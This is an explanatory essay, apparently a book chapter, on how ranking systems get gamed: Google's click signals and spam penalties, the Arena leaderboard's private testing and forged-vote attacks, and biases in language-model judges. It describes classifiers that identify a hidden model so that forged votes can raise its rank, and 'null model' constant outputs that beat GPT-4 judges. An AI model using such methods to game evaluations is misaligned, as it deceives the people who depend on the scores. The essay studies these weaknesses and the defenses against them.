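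Pandu Nayak, a Google vice president for search, testified in the antitrust case *United States v. Google* that a system called Navboost records which results people click on for each query and that it is one of Google's important ranking signals. Navboost draws on 13 months of data. Bing would need more than 17 years to collect as much, according to the court's August 2024 opinion.

The two sides in the trial disagreed about how much the volume of data matters. Google's lawyers had asked the computer scientist Edward Fox to test this. The US Department of Justice (2023) published trial slides that show some of his findings as differences in raters' scores for the top five search results. Google led Bing by 3.924 points, while a frozen and a retrained version of Google differed by 0.113 points, with a margin of error of 0.117. Taken at face value, the second difference is about 3% of the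 first and may be zero. The expert who presented the slides disputed Fox's conclusions, and the court found that user data improves quality at every stage of search.

Clicks are also easy to fake, especially for rare queries. Suppose a page gets 10% of the clicks for its query, and someone arranges 50 extra searches that all end in a click on it.

| Genuine searches | Genuine clicks on the page | Share of clicks before | Share after 50 fake searches |
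|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 10% | 55% |
| 50,000 | 5,000 | 10% | 10.1% |

In 2014 Rand Fishkin, who founded the SEO company Moz, asked followers on Twitter to search for "IMEC Lab" and click on a post on his blog. About 200 people seem to have taken part, and the post rose from seventh place to first within hours. This is consistent with the clicks causing the rise, but a test of one obscure query without a control doesn't prove that they did.

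Google has said little about its defenses. One of its patents on ranking by user behavior describes allowing only one vote per browser cookie or internet address for each pair of query and page. It also describes discarding all data from users whose clicks look unnatural, for instance because they click too often per minute or in strange positions. Internal documentation that leaked in 2024 has separate fields for good clicks, bad clicks and "squashed" clicks, which suggests that Google limits how much a large number of clicks can count. The patent does not prove that Google uses these methods, and the leaked documents do not give weights. A limit of one vote per person would stop a crude program from voting repeatedly, but it would not stop 200 real followers from voting once each.

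### Manual actions and appeals

When pages get past all of this, Google's staff can impose a manual action, which demotes or removes a page, a section or an entire site for breaking Google's written spam policies. Google notifies the owner through Search Console, its free service for site owners. The notice names the policy and often gives examples of offending pages. After fixing the problem, the owner can file a reconsideration request explaining what has changed, and a person at Google reviews it. In 2002, Search King received no such notice and had no such way to request a review.

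In 2013 Matt Cutts, then head of Google's webspam team, said that Google was taking about 400,000 manual actions a month and receiving about 20,000 reconsideration requests. That is one appeal for every twenty penalties, perhaps because most of the penalties hit blatant spam, whose owners could abandon the site and start another. Google sent about 6 million messages about manual actions in 2017 and 4 million in 2018. These totals would be more informative if Google also regularly published how many appeals succeed and how long they take.

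Most sites that lose their rank are demoted by an algorithm, and their owners get no notice and can't appeal. After a September 2023 update that was supposed to favor helpful content, many owners of small sites said that Google had demoted them by mistake. Search Engine Journal quotes one who said that none of these legitimate sites had recovered nine months later. Owners may be biased about their own sites, so the complaints don't establish how many of the demotions were errors. But without an explanation, an owner can't tell whether a demotion was a mistake, and may spend months fixing things that didn't cause it.

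### A year of product reviews

The most careful outside test of whether Google is keeping up with low-quality content is *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024), which studied product reviews. Reviewers often earn a commission when a reader buys something through an affiliate link, which gives them a reason to publish whatever ranks well. The researchers collected the top 20 results for 7,392 queries, such as "best headphones" and "best anvils", from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which passes on Google's results. They collected results in August 2022 and then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. For comparison, they used ChatNoir, a research search engine that ranks pages with a simple word-matching formula.

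| | Google (via Startpage) | Bing | DuckDuckGo | ChatNoir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results with affiliate links | 29% | 42% | 41% | 18% |
| Spam sites among the most frequent sites | 9% | 23% | 31% | 3% |

Only 2.35% of pages in the large web collection that ChatNoir searches had affiliate links. On Google and Bing, pages nearer the top had more of these links on average, and their text was more repetitive. The correlation between rank and the average number of affiliate links was −0.99, but it compares averages at each rank, so it would be useless for predicting where a single page ranks.

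ChatNoir found fewer bad reviews partly because it found fewer reviews. Only 39% of its results were reviews, compared with 54% on Startpage, and half of its most frequent sites were shops. It also has too few users to be worth spamming. If Google switched to ChatNoir's formula, spammers would presumably learn to exploit it within weeks. ChatNoir's low figures therefore don't mean that a simple formula is better.

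Bevendorff and colleagues conclude that Google's updates help noticeably but mostly not for long. Spam sites often disappeared from the results within two weeks of an update. After September 2022, the number of affiliate links on the most heavily monetized pages dropped sharply, but it crept back up between updates. By the end of the year, Google had less affiliate spam than at the start. Bing cut its affiliate spam by almost 70% between February and August 2023, though from an extremely high level. Text became more repetitive on all the search engines.

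A Google spokesperson told Gizmodo that the study "looked narrowly at product review content" and did not reflect the overall quality of search. This is a fair objection to the study's title, because product reviews are unusually profitable to fake. The study also did not collect anyone's judgment of whether the results were useful. It counted links and measured vocabulary, but an honest, carefully tested review can have affiliate links too. Google could have responded by publishing its own raters' scores for the same year, but it did not.

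### The 2024 spam policies

Bevendorff and colleagues also noticed that magazines were the most common newcomers among the frequent sites. A low-quality review section attached to a respected magazine was apparently a good business. Some of the spam sites were probably once legitimate sites that someone had bought or hijacked. In March 2024 Google announced three policies that dealt with practices of this kind:

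- Scaled content abuse means producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings. The rule applies whether people or software wrote the pages, so Google does not have to prove that a text came from AI.
- Expired domain abuse means buying a lapsed web address and filling it with poor content that benefits from the old site's reputation, such as casino pages at the former address of a primary school.
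- Site reputation abuse means publishing a third party's content on a trusted site to exploit that site's ranking.

Google expected the new measures, together with a change to its main ranking systems, to cut low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 40%. In April it reported a cut of 45%. It did not say how it had defined or sampled such content, or how much there had been before. A 45% cut could mean a fall from 20% of results to 11%, or from 2% to 1.1%, and users would be far more likely to notice the first.

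Independent measurements since then are too limited to check the claim. *The enshittification of online search?*, a technical report from December 2025, compared Google, Bing and Apple on coding questions, using the average rank of the first result from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Bing did best. But the comparison assumes that Stack Overflow has the best coding advice, and it doesn't follow the search engines over time. According to the report, reliable long-term assessments of search quality are lacking.

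### The European investigation

The site reputation abuse policy became the most disputed of the three because it affected established publishers. Google began enforcing it in May 2024 and clarified that November that a newspaper's own involvement in a partner's pages did not exempt them. According to Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024), hiding the pages from search did not automatically lift a penalty, and moving them elsewhere on the same domain could make matters worse. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Site Reputation Abuse Enforcement To Europe* (2025) reported that a wave of manual actions reached Italian, Spanish and other European sites in January 2025.

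On 13 November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Markets Act, which requires Google to treat business users of its search engine fairly. According to SCL's *European Commission launches investigation into potential Digital Markets Act breach by Google* (2025), the Commission thought the policy appeared to hit "a common and legitimate way for publishers to monetise their websites". It aimed to finish within 12 months and could fine Google up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

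Google's *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam* gives the example of a dubious payday lender that pays a respected site to host its pages. Readers then think they are dealing with the respected site, and ranking systems treat the pages as the site's own. Google added that a German court had dismissed a claim against its policy on such pages, finding the policy reasonable and consistently applied. *Defending news readers from the overreach of Google’s anti-spam policy*, by the publishers' association News Media Europe (2025), replied that the policy deprives thousands of publishers of revenue and protects Google's ranking systems more than the public.

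Both sides have a point, because the policy is based on how a page came to be on a site, which is only a rough guide to the page's quality. A newspaper's coupon section, run by a partner, may have accurate coupons. But it may also, with no benefit to readers, outrank a better coupon site purely because the newspaper's journalism has earned a good reputation.

In May 2026 Google offered the Commission changes that it did not publish in full. The resulting changes took effect on 30 August. According to Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), manual actions under the policy no longer affect search results inside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). Google may instead separate the disputed section from the rest of the site, so that over time it ranks on its own. The penalties remain elsewhere. Owners still get a notice and can request reconsideration,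 after which eligible sites can now take a dispute to mediation.

Rijo (2026) points out in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30* that the two methods may leave a page with much the same ranking. A penalty pushes the page down, while separation only removes the help it got from its host. Separation seems fairer, since a good coupon section can still rank well on its own merits. But it is a weaker deterrent, because a publisher who tries the scheme keeps whatever it earns before the separation takes effect. Rijo notes that Google has not said how long that takes.

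The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, welcomed what he called the "repeal" of the policy and said the Commission would monitor the new one, according to Reuters' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026). Google says it remains committed to the policy. The Commission did not say in its August statement that it had closed the case.

### Published rules and secret weights

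Google tells site owners a good deal about what it wants and very little about how it calculates a rank.

| Published | Secret |
|---|---|
| Spam policies | The thresholds at which software treats a page as spam |
| Rater guidelines | Raters' scores and the reports behind launch decisions |
| Names and dates of major updates | Details of most of the thousands of smaller changes |
| Notices of manual actions, to the owner | A site's scores in the ranking algorithms |

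The main argument for secrecy is that exact weights would help cheats most. If Google announced that pages of 1,500 words rank best, content farms would write 1,500 words on even the simplest topics. Publishing a general aim is safer. A site that wants to look as if it tests vacuum cleaners can fake a few photographs, but faking more evidence eventually becomes harder than buying the vacuum cleaners. A 2019 EU regulation made a similar compromise. It required search engines to describe their main ranking parameters, but did not require them to disclose algorithms or details that would enable manipulation.

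The argument against secrecy is that outsiders have to trust what Google says about its mistakes and motives, including whether it favors its own services. Its statements about clicks are a good reason not to. For years Google's representatives played down clicks as a ranking signal when site owners asked about them, and only testimony under oath established how important Navboost was. Google can easily justify hiding how it filters fake clicks, but it had much less reason to obscure the fact that clicks matter. People who sold fake clicks had already guessed it, so the site owners who believed Google were the ones misled.

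Google could publish error rates without revealing any weights or showing spammers how to rank higher. It could report how many appeals succeed, or let independent auditors count the mistakes in a random sample of demoted sites.

Checking Google's results from outside may be getting harder. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites trade reports that, since September 2026, Google has served altered results to programs it suspects of tracking rankings, replacing some of the tracked sites with social media and forums. One tracking company found this on 8% of its pages, and another, Ahrefs, put the share at 5% to 20%, depending on the provider. Google understandably wants to discourage automated copying of its results. But if the reports are right, Google is now cloaking, the practice for which it removed BMW in 2006, and a study like that of Bevendorff and colleagues would now risk measuring results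 that no user saw.

European rules will give rival search engines and AI chatbots better data, in the form of daily search records at cost-based prices. Google lost its attempt to strip more than 90% of the unique queries from those records, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*. But the rules are meant to help competitors build better search engines, and a competitor that finds a flaw in Google's results has more reason to exploit it than to publish it.

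## Chatbot Arena: private testing, rigged votes and a router trained on the votes

Unlike Google, which pays its raters and gives them written guidelines, the Arena leaderboard relies on volunteers, who ask whatever they like and decide for themselves which of two answers is better. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became LMArena and, in 2026, Arena. Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by Arena's scores.

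### How votes become scores

A user types a prompt, and Arena shows answers from two models it picks at random. It hides the models' names until the user has voted for the better answer or for a tie, so that people judge the answers and not the companies.

A model's share of wins would be a poor score, because a model that happened to meet weak opponents would look better than it is. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that is also common in sports and online games. It gives each AI model a rating R and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

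P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

If A has a rating of 1,500 and B has 1,450, the exponent is −50/400 = −0.125. Ten to the power of −0.125 is 0.75, so A should win 1/1.75, or about 57%, of their battles. A lead of 100 points corresponds to 64%, and a lead of 10 points to 51.4%. A computer searches for the ratings that make the actual votes most likely, counting a tie as half a win for each side.

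This method can compare models that have never been matched against each other. If A leads B by 50 points and B leads C by 50, A should beat C 64% of the time. The ratings are estimates, so Arena publishes an uncertainty range for each. When two models' ranges overlap, a few hundred more votes could easily reverse their order.

### Llama 4 in April 2025

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, and advertised it with an Arena score of 1417. The announcement, which Willison reproduces, credited that score to "an experimental chat version" of Maverick. That version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta had not released that version, and the Maverick that people could download gave shorter answers and lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style that voters had seen. Arena then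 added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, where it ranked 32nd on 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

Arena published more than 2,000 of the battles. In a statement that Willison quotes, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was customized to appeal to human voters. Meta replied that it often tries out variants and had optimized this one for conversation. Meta had also put "Experimental" in the model's name, but many users assumed the score belonged to the public release.

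The drop of 30 places exaggerates the difference in quality, because many models had nearly the same score. There is also no sign of false votes. People preferred the experimental version, and someone who wants a chatty assistant might be better off with it. The score was misleading because nobody could get the model that received it. This resembles BMW's cloaking, although BMW did not label the pages it showed Google as experimental.

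### Correcting for style

Longer and more heavily formatted answers tend to win votes, from people as well as from judge models. Since 2024 Arena has offered a correction called style control, which takes into account how the two answers in a battle differ in length and in their use of headings, lists and bold text:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A − s)/400)).

Here s is the number of points A gains from its style in that battle. The computer uses all the votes to estimate the value of each feature together with the ratings.

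Suppose A and B are equally good, but A writes longer answers and wins 55% of their battles. Without the correction, A would lead by 35 points. If voters in general favor answers of that extra length by the same margin, s is 35 and the corrected ratings are equal.

Style control removes only the average effect of the features it counts. Some answers are long because they ramble and others because they cover a case that the shorter answer missed, but the correction discounts both equally. Flattery and jokes may also win votes, and a developer can optimize for whatever the formula leaves out. Correcting for length and formatting would probably have removed only part of the experimental Maverick's appeal.

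### The Leaderboard Illusion

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested far more than one experimental version. They studied about 2 million battles involving 243 models from 42 developers, mostly between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They disclosed this and said they began the study because Arena seemed to show one of Cohere's open-weight models less often than rival proprietary models.

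Arena leaves private tests out of the data it publishes, so the team collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked both models in each one who they were. The answers revealed the developers behind many codenames. Asking also made Arena discard the vote, so the study did not affect the scores. The team counted 27 private variants from Meta in the month before Llama 4 came out, or 43 including those on Arena's image leaderboard. Google had 10, and academic laboratories had none. These counts are approximate because models sometimes misidentify their developer.

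A developer could see the scores of all its variants and publish only the best. It also learned what voters were asking, since each battle sends the user's prompt to the developers of both models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. This is partly because Arena showed some models much more often than others. On its busiest day, a model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for one from the startup Reka. Arena had also almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though it listed only 47 as retired.

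Old prompts are useful because voters reuse some of them. Of the prompts that Arena sent to Cohere in December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January.

To measure how useful such data is, the team trained three copies of a small Cohere model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena. It compared each copy's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the answers. The team also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge.

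| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112%, while the MMLU score fell slightly. Singh and colleagues suggest that developers may be overfitting, meaning that their models learn the peculiarities of Arena rather than how to give better answers in general. A more innocent explanation is that practice on real users' questions should make a model better at answering them, while there is no obvious reason it would teach the facts that MMLU tests. How much of the gain counts as gaming depends on how closely Arena's users resemble a developer's other customers. The resemblance was probably loose for business customers, since Arena's 12,000-character prompt limit excluded the long documents that many companies work with.

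Retiring models can also distort the ratings of those that remain. If Susan beats Ronald at chess and tennis, and Tom beats Susan at chess, we can guess that Tom would beat Ronald at chess, but we can't guess who would win at tennis. Similarly, old votes may be a poor guide to how models compare on current prompts. The share of Arena's prompts in English fell from over 80% in April 2023 to nearly 50% in January 2025. The team simulated four models whose strengths depended on the task and changed the mix of tasks halfway through. Removing one model at that point changed the final order of all four.

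### What a developer gains by picking the best of 27

Suppose that a developer tests N equally good variants, each with a true score of R. Votes are noisy, so each measured score misses R by a random amount, with a standard deviation of σ. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest measured score will on average be

R + σ × m(N),

where m(N) is the average of the largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. For 27 variants, m is almost exactly 2. With a σ of 10 points, the developer can expect to publish a score about 20 points too high, even though none of the variants is better than the others.

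| Variants tested | Average excess of the best score | Predicted win rate against an equally good rival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 50% |
| 2 | 6 points | 50.8% |
| 10 | 15 points | 52.2% |
| 27 | 20 points | 52.9% |
| 50 | 22 points | 53.2% |

A spread of 10 points is realistic. After n battles against evenly matched opponents whose ratings are known, σ is about 347/√n, which is 10 points after 1,200 battles. The excess shrinks as the winning variant collects more votes, because the new votes played no part in its selection. It falls from 20 points to 10 after 1,200 more battles, and to 2 after 10,800 more. By then the developer has already had the launch publicity.

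Singh and colleagues tried this on Arena itself by entering the same model, Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models scored between them. They also entered two variants of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

Their simulations suggested much larger gains, but the paper's two figures are inconsistent. It gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants and about 50 from testing 20. The result depends on how widely the simulated scores vary, which the researchers had to assume. If the variants differ in quality, the one with the highest score is probably one that voters do like better, which means much of the gain isn't measurement error. Testing several variants is still unfair to a rival who enters only one model.

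### Arena's reply and its rules in 2026

Arena published a point-by-point reply saying that the simulated gains had nothing to do with its own data. It also said that testing 50 variants would add only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this advantage would disappear as new votes came in. The formula above gives about 14 points for the same case, so Arena's figure is plausible.

Arena also said that the difference between the two identical models' scores was within the expected statistical noise. This is true, but the experiment was meant to show how noise can affect rankings, and it put four other models between the two identical copies.

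Arena also objected to a figure of 8.8% for the share of open models, which it put at 40.9%. The gap is mostly due to definitions. The paper's 8.9% covers only fully open-source models, and adding its separate figure for open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%. Arena was right that the 112% gain came from a judge model's verdicts on a fixed set of prompts, so it doesn't show how much a model would gain from real voters.

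On the central facts, Arena did not dispute that Meta had tested 27 variants, and it confirmed that it shows the best models more often. It pointed out that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use it. Since January it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, more than for OpenAI. However, it promised to state explicitly that everyone may test several variants, which suggests the policy had not made this clear.

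The study ended with five recommendations. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), its policy as of 30 April, fully adopts one of them.

| Singh and colleagues' recommendation | Arena's policy in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested | Results for unreleased models go only to the developer, who can also withdraw a model |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | As many as Arena's system can handle |
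| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such rule |
| Show pairs more often when the result is uncertain | Usually equal chances, with more battles for new and leading models |
| List every retired model | Adopted |

Arena did add other protections. If a developer tests a model privately and then releases it, Arena marks the score as preliminary until the model has collected enough fresh votes. In 2025 it had promised this only for developers who tested more than 10 variants at once. A developer who wants an early score must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release, and must make it public within two weeks. If the released model is different, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until it can test the model again.

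The rule on identical models would have kept the experimental Maverick off the leaderboard, but it relies on the developer being honest or somebody noticing the difference. The preliminary label deals reasonably well with lucky scores. Neither rule changes who gets the data, because Arena still shares conversations with developers who test unreleased models, and a developer who tests more of them presumably learns more.

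The April policy also allowed developers of public models to choose a system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before the user's question. A developer could use this to make a model friendlier to voters than to customers. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, apparently a later version of the policy, does not include this permission.

### Forged votes

These rules apply to developers, but anyone can vote. Arena hides the models' names, so a person who wants to help a particular model must first recognize its answers. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), by researchers at Google, Berkeley and other institutions, tested how difficult this is with 22 models. Asking "Who are you?" usually works, but Arena throws out votes when an answer contains a model's name. The researchers instead gave every model the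 same prompts 50 times, counted the words in the answers, and trained a simple classifier to pick out the target model. With the best prompts, the classifier was right more than 95% of the time for most models. A developer promoting its own model could identify it even more reliably by logging every answer its servers send and checking whether the answer shown on Arena matches one of them.

The researchers then added forged votes to a copy of 1.7 million real ones and recalculated the ratings.

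| Change in rank | Forged votes | Prompts the attacker has to send |
|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker needs so many prompts because the target appears in only a small share of battles. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to use the other battles too. Ratings in the Bradley–Terry model depend on each other, so a vote between two other models can help the target, for example by making the model just above it lose. The paper reports that hundreds of forged votes can be enough to raise a model's rank. With 20,000 forged votes, voting only for the target raised it by about 4 places on average, while voting strategically in every battle raised it by about 10. In one test, the target gained 5 places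 or more without appearing in any battle.

In these simulations, the attacker knew which models were answering. In a smaller simulation with 25 models, the attacker had to identify them from their answers, and the average gain was three to five places. Correcting the ratings for answer length didn't prevent the attack either.

Defenses can make such attacks more expensive. The first study estimates an attacker's total cost as

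cost = accounts × price per account + actions × price per action + cost of the classifier.

With no defenses, the attacker pays for little except the classifier, which costs about $440. Requiring a login and limiting what each account can do increases the first term. If each account could send only 100 prompts, lifting the second-ranked model to first place would take 450 accounts. Refusing repeated prompts increases the second term, because the attacker has to prepare each new prompt for about $2.20. If all 45,000 prompts had to be new, they would cost $99,000. This would stop most fans of a model, but a large developer could easily afford it and would have more to fear from getting caught.

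Arena can also look for people whose votes differ from everyone else's. Both studies found that an attacker can often escape detection by voting in line with the public ranking in some battles. The first study suggests publishing slightly wrong scores so that attackers who copy them can be detected, but this also misleads honest readers. Min and colleagues tried discarding votes for unlikely winners. Their strategic attacks still raised the target model six or seven places under the strictest filter they tried, and such a filter would also discard honest votes for a model whose rating is too low.

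When the first study came out, Arena knew of no attempts to rig the leaderboard. It already had bot protection, limits on how often people could vote and software to detect suspicious users, and it was adding logins. A careful attacker would be hard to notice, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. Identity checks would help against one person with 450 accounts, the equivalent of a link farm, but not against someone who pays 450 real people to vote, the equivalent of paid links.

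The order at the top can be fragile even without cheating. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) found that removing very few votes could change that order, if they were the votes that affected the ranking most. It found similar results for other leaderboards based on votes, including ones for images and web design.

A leaderboard could at least publish how much rigging a result would withstand. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026) calculates this for pairs of models, using Arena's public votes up to August 2024. Suppose A has beaten B by 600 votes to 400. Without rigging, A would still have won if at most 199 of its votes were forged, or if at most 99 were switched from B. The paper's guarantees are somewhat lower, by 10% and 12% for one pair, because they also allow for chance variation in the honest votes. They don't depend on guessing which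 voters are dishonest. Votes in battles between other pairs, which give Min and colleagues' attack much of its power, don't affect a pair's guarantee.

### Max, a router trained on the votes

Early in 2026 Arena released Max, a router trained on more than five million votes. Max sends each prompt to the model it predicts will answer best. Arena tested it under a codename in ordinary battles, where it came first overall, with a score of 1500, and in both coding and math. A faster version scored 1495 and began its answers more than 16 seconds sooner than the next-best model. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the slower version would beat the faster one only 50.7% of the time, which helps explain why Arena made the faster one the default for people who chat with a single model on its site.

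In February 2026, Arena (2026) offered Max only for text, but it has since extended Max to images, web search and coding. For questions about images, Arena reports that Max sent 62% of prompts to one OpenAI model, gpt-5.2-chat-latest, and gained 12 points by sending the rest elsewhere. This is a small improvement, equivalent to winning 51.7% of battles. Max beat the best single model in most of the categories Arena tested, but came second in the two for editing images.

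Votes on Arena now affect which model receives real requests, as well as which one has the highest score. If voters favor a pleasant style over a correct answer, a router trained on their votes may do the same. Max's high score can't rule this out, because it comes from the same kind of votes. Arena also tested Max on standard benchmarks that it had not specifically optimized the router for, and found that Max did about as well as the leading models. This is some evidence that Max chooses models that are good at more than pleasing voters.

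Max can choose only among the models that were available when Arena last trained it, so a new model gets no traffic from Max until the next periodic update, however good it is. In the meantime, its developer can enter it in battles and has a stronger reason to care about how people vote.

### Selling evaluations to developers

Arena started selling evaluations to AI developers and other companies in September 2025, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Customers get detailed analyses of how their models perform, based on feedback from Arena's users. Arena's annualized revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was $30 million in January 2026. It had reached $100 million by June, according to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar* (2026). Investors valued the company at $1.7 billion in January and $3.1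 billion in October, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

The research firm Sacra says customers pay according to how many battles, votes and prompts they use. If private tests are part of this paid service, limiting each developer to three variants would cost Arena money, which may be one reason it has not adopted this limit. But Arena presents itself as a neutral third party, and its evaluations would be worth much less if buyers stopped believing this. There is no evidence that paying customers get higher scores. However, Arena now earns money from developers it ranks, and its own router competes with their models for users.

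In July 2026, Arena also launched AutoEvals, which ranks models without waiting for people to vote, according to its *Product Changelog*. AutoEvals uses reward models, which are AI models that predict from millions of past votes which answers people would prefer.

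## Language models as selectors: winning by style, length and self-description

In many systems, including Arena's AutoEvals, software now reads text that people used to read. Judge models score answers, and agents choose tools by reading their descriptions. In both cases the candidate writes the text, so it can influence the choice without doing the job any better. Search engines had the same problem in the 1990s, when they relied on page owners to describe their own pages.

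### The keywords meta tag

The keywords meta tag is a line in a web page's code where the owner can list words that describe the page. Infoseek, AltaVista and Inktomi began to index these words in 1996, and Lycos followed in 1997, according to ClickZ's *Death of a Meta Tag*. A florist could list "roses" and "wedding bouquets" even if the page was mostly pictures. But the florist could also list "roses" two hundred times, or add popular words that had nothing to do with flowers. Browsers do not display the tag, so the florist could do this without putting off visitors.

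Lycos dropped the keywords meta tag in 1998. AltaVista dropped it in July 2002, saying that repetition and spam had made it unreliable. That October, the search journalist Danny Sullivan declared it "dead, dead, dead", according to Search Engine Watch (2009). In September 2009, Google (2009) confirmed that its web search ignored the tag and had done so for years because of abuse. Google sometimes shows the description tag, which site owners also write, under a search result, but does not use it for ranking.

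A candidate's description of itself is weak evidence, but it can still be useful if it carries so little weight that few people bother to fake it. In 2002, Inktomi still used the keywords tag as one minor factor among many, and kept it as long as its own tests showed that it helped. Even an honest list of keywords could only show what a page was about, not whether it was any good.

### How a judge model scores answers

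In single-answer judging, a judge model reads a question and one answer and scores the answer, for example from 1 to 10. In pairwise judging, it reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. A model's win rate is then the share of questions on which the judge prefers its answer to a fixed reference model's answer. The benchmark MT-Bench uses single-answer judging on 80 questions, while AlpacaEval 2.0 uses pairwise judging on 805.

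Pairwise judging doesn't require the judge to interpret a scoring scale, but it makes the order of the answers matter. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four older families of open-weight models as judges, showing them pairs of answers in both orders. In 55.4% of cases, swapping the answers changed which one the judge picked. A judge that chose at random would contradict itself half the time, so random errors can't explain this. The judges usually picked whichever answer came first. The standard remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as ties. This removes the advantage of coming first, but here it would also discard more than half of the verdicts.

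Better judges are less prone to this problem. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared eight judges on one dataset and found that the more accurate ones changed their verdicts much less often when the order of the answers changed (a correlation of −0.957). The paper also tested whether adding harmless padding to answers would sway the judges. Its measure of this bias was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and about 0.13 for a much stronger model from MiniMax. An operator can therefore reduce the advantage of long answers by paying for a better judge, but probably can't eliminate it.

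### Judging one's own family

If a judge ranks answers from its own model family first, it may be biased, or those answers may be the best. Awuni and colleagues distinguish between these explanations by having different judges rate the same answers. The answers from a judge's family all came from other models in that family, not from the judge itself.

| Family that wrote the answers | Share won with a judge from the same family | Share won with the other three judges | Difference in points |
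|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

A simpler method would have compared how each judge treated its own answers with how it treated the other models' answers. By that measure, Qwen looks heavily biased, at 16 points, and Yi looks unbiased, but only because Qwen wrote the strongest answers and Yi the weakest.

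Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, found the same bias in eight newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model answered 620 questions from practicing US physicians, then ranked all eight answers without knowing who had written them. For each answer the team computed

bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the judge that wrote it.

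All eight models favored themselves, by an average of 1.22 places. The bias was about half as large in simulated conversations with patients. Telling the judges who had written each answer weakened the bias by only 0.09 places, so it does not seem to depend on recognizing a name. Awuni and colleagues suggest that familiarity explains much of the bias, although they don't treat their evidence as proof of a cause. Each word fragment was about twice as predictable to the judges in their own family's text as in other text, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%.

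Two other analyses found no such preference. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tested for it in answers from three model families and found differences that chance could easily explain. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyzed earlier experiments in which language models preferred model-written text but people did not. It found that the models shared this preference but had no detectable extra preference for their own writing. Its author sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question bears on that business.

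The evidence for a family preference seems stronger for judging answers, since both positive studies measured it directly and controlled for quality. But the size of the preference varies with the task and the models. Even a small bias could change a ranking, since the median gap between neighboring models in one AlpacaEval top ten was 1.1 points. Awuni and colleagues measured an average family advantage of 6.7 points.

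A developer whose model serves as the judge may therefore gain without doing anything. According to Ansari and colleagues, OpenAI's models are the most popular judges in medical AI benchmarking. A rival might get part of this advantage by training on text written by models in the judge's family, making its answers more familiar to the judge.

### A constant answer that beat real models

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* how badly a judge, in this case a 2023 version of GPT-4, could fail. They built "null models", programs that ignore the question and always return the same text.

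| Benchmark | Null model | Best verified real model at the time |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate corrected for length | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

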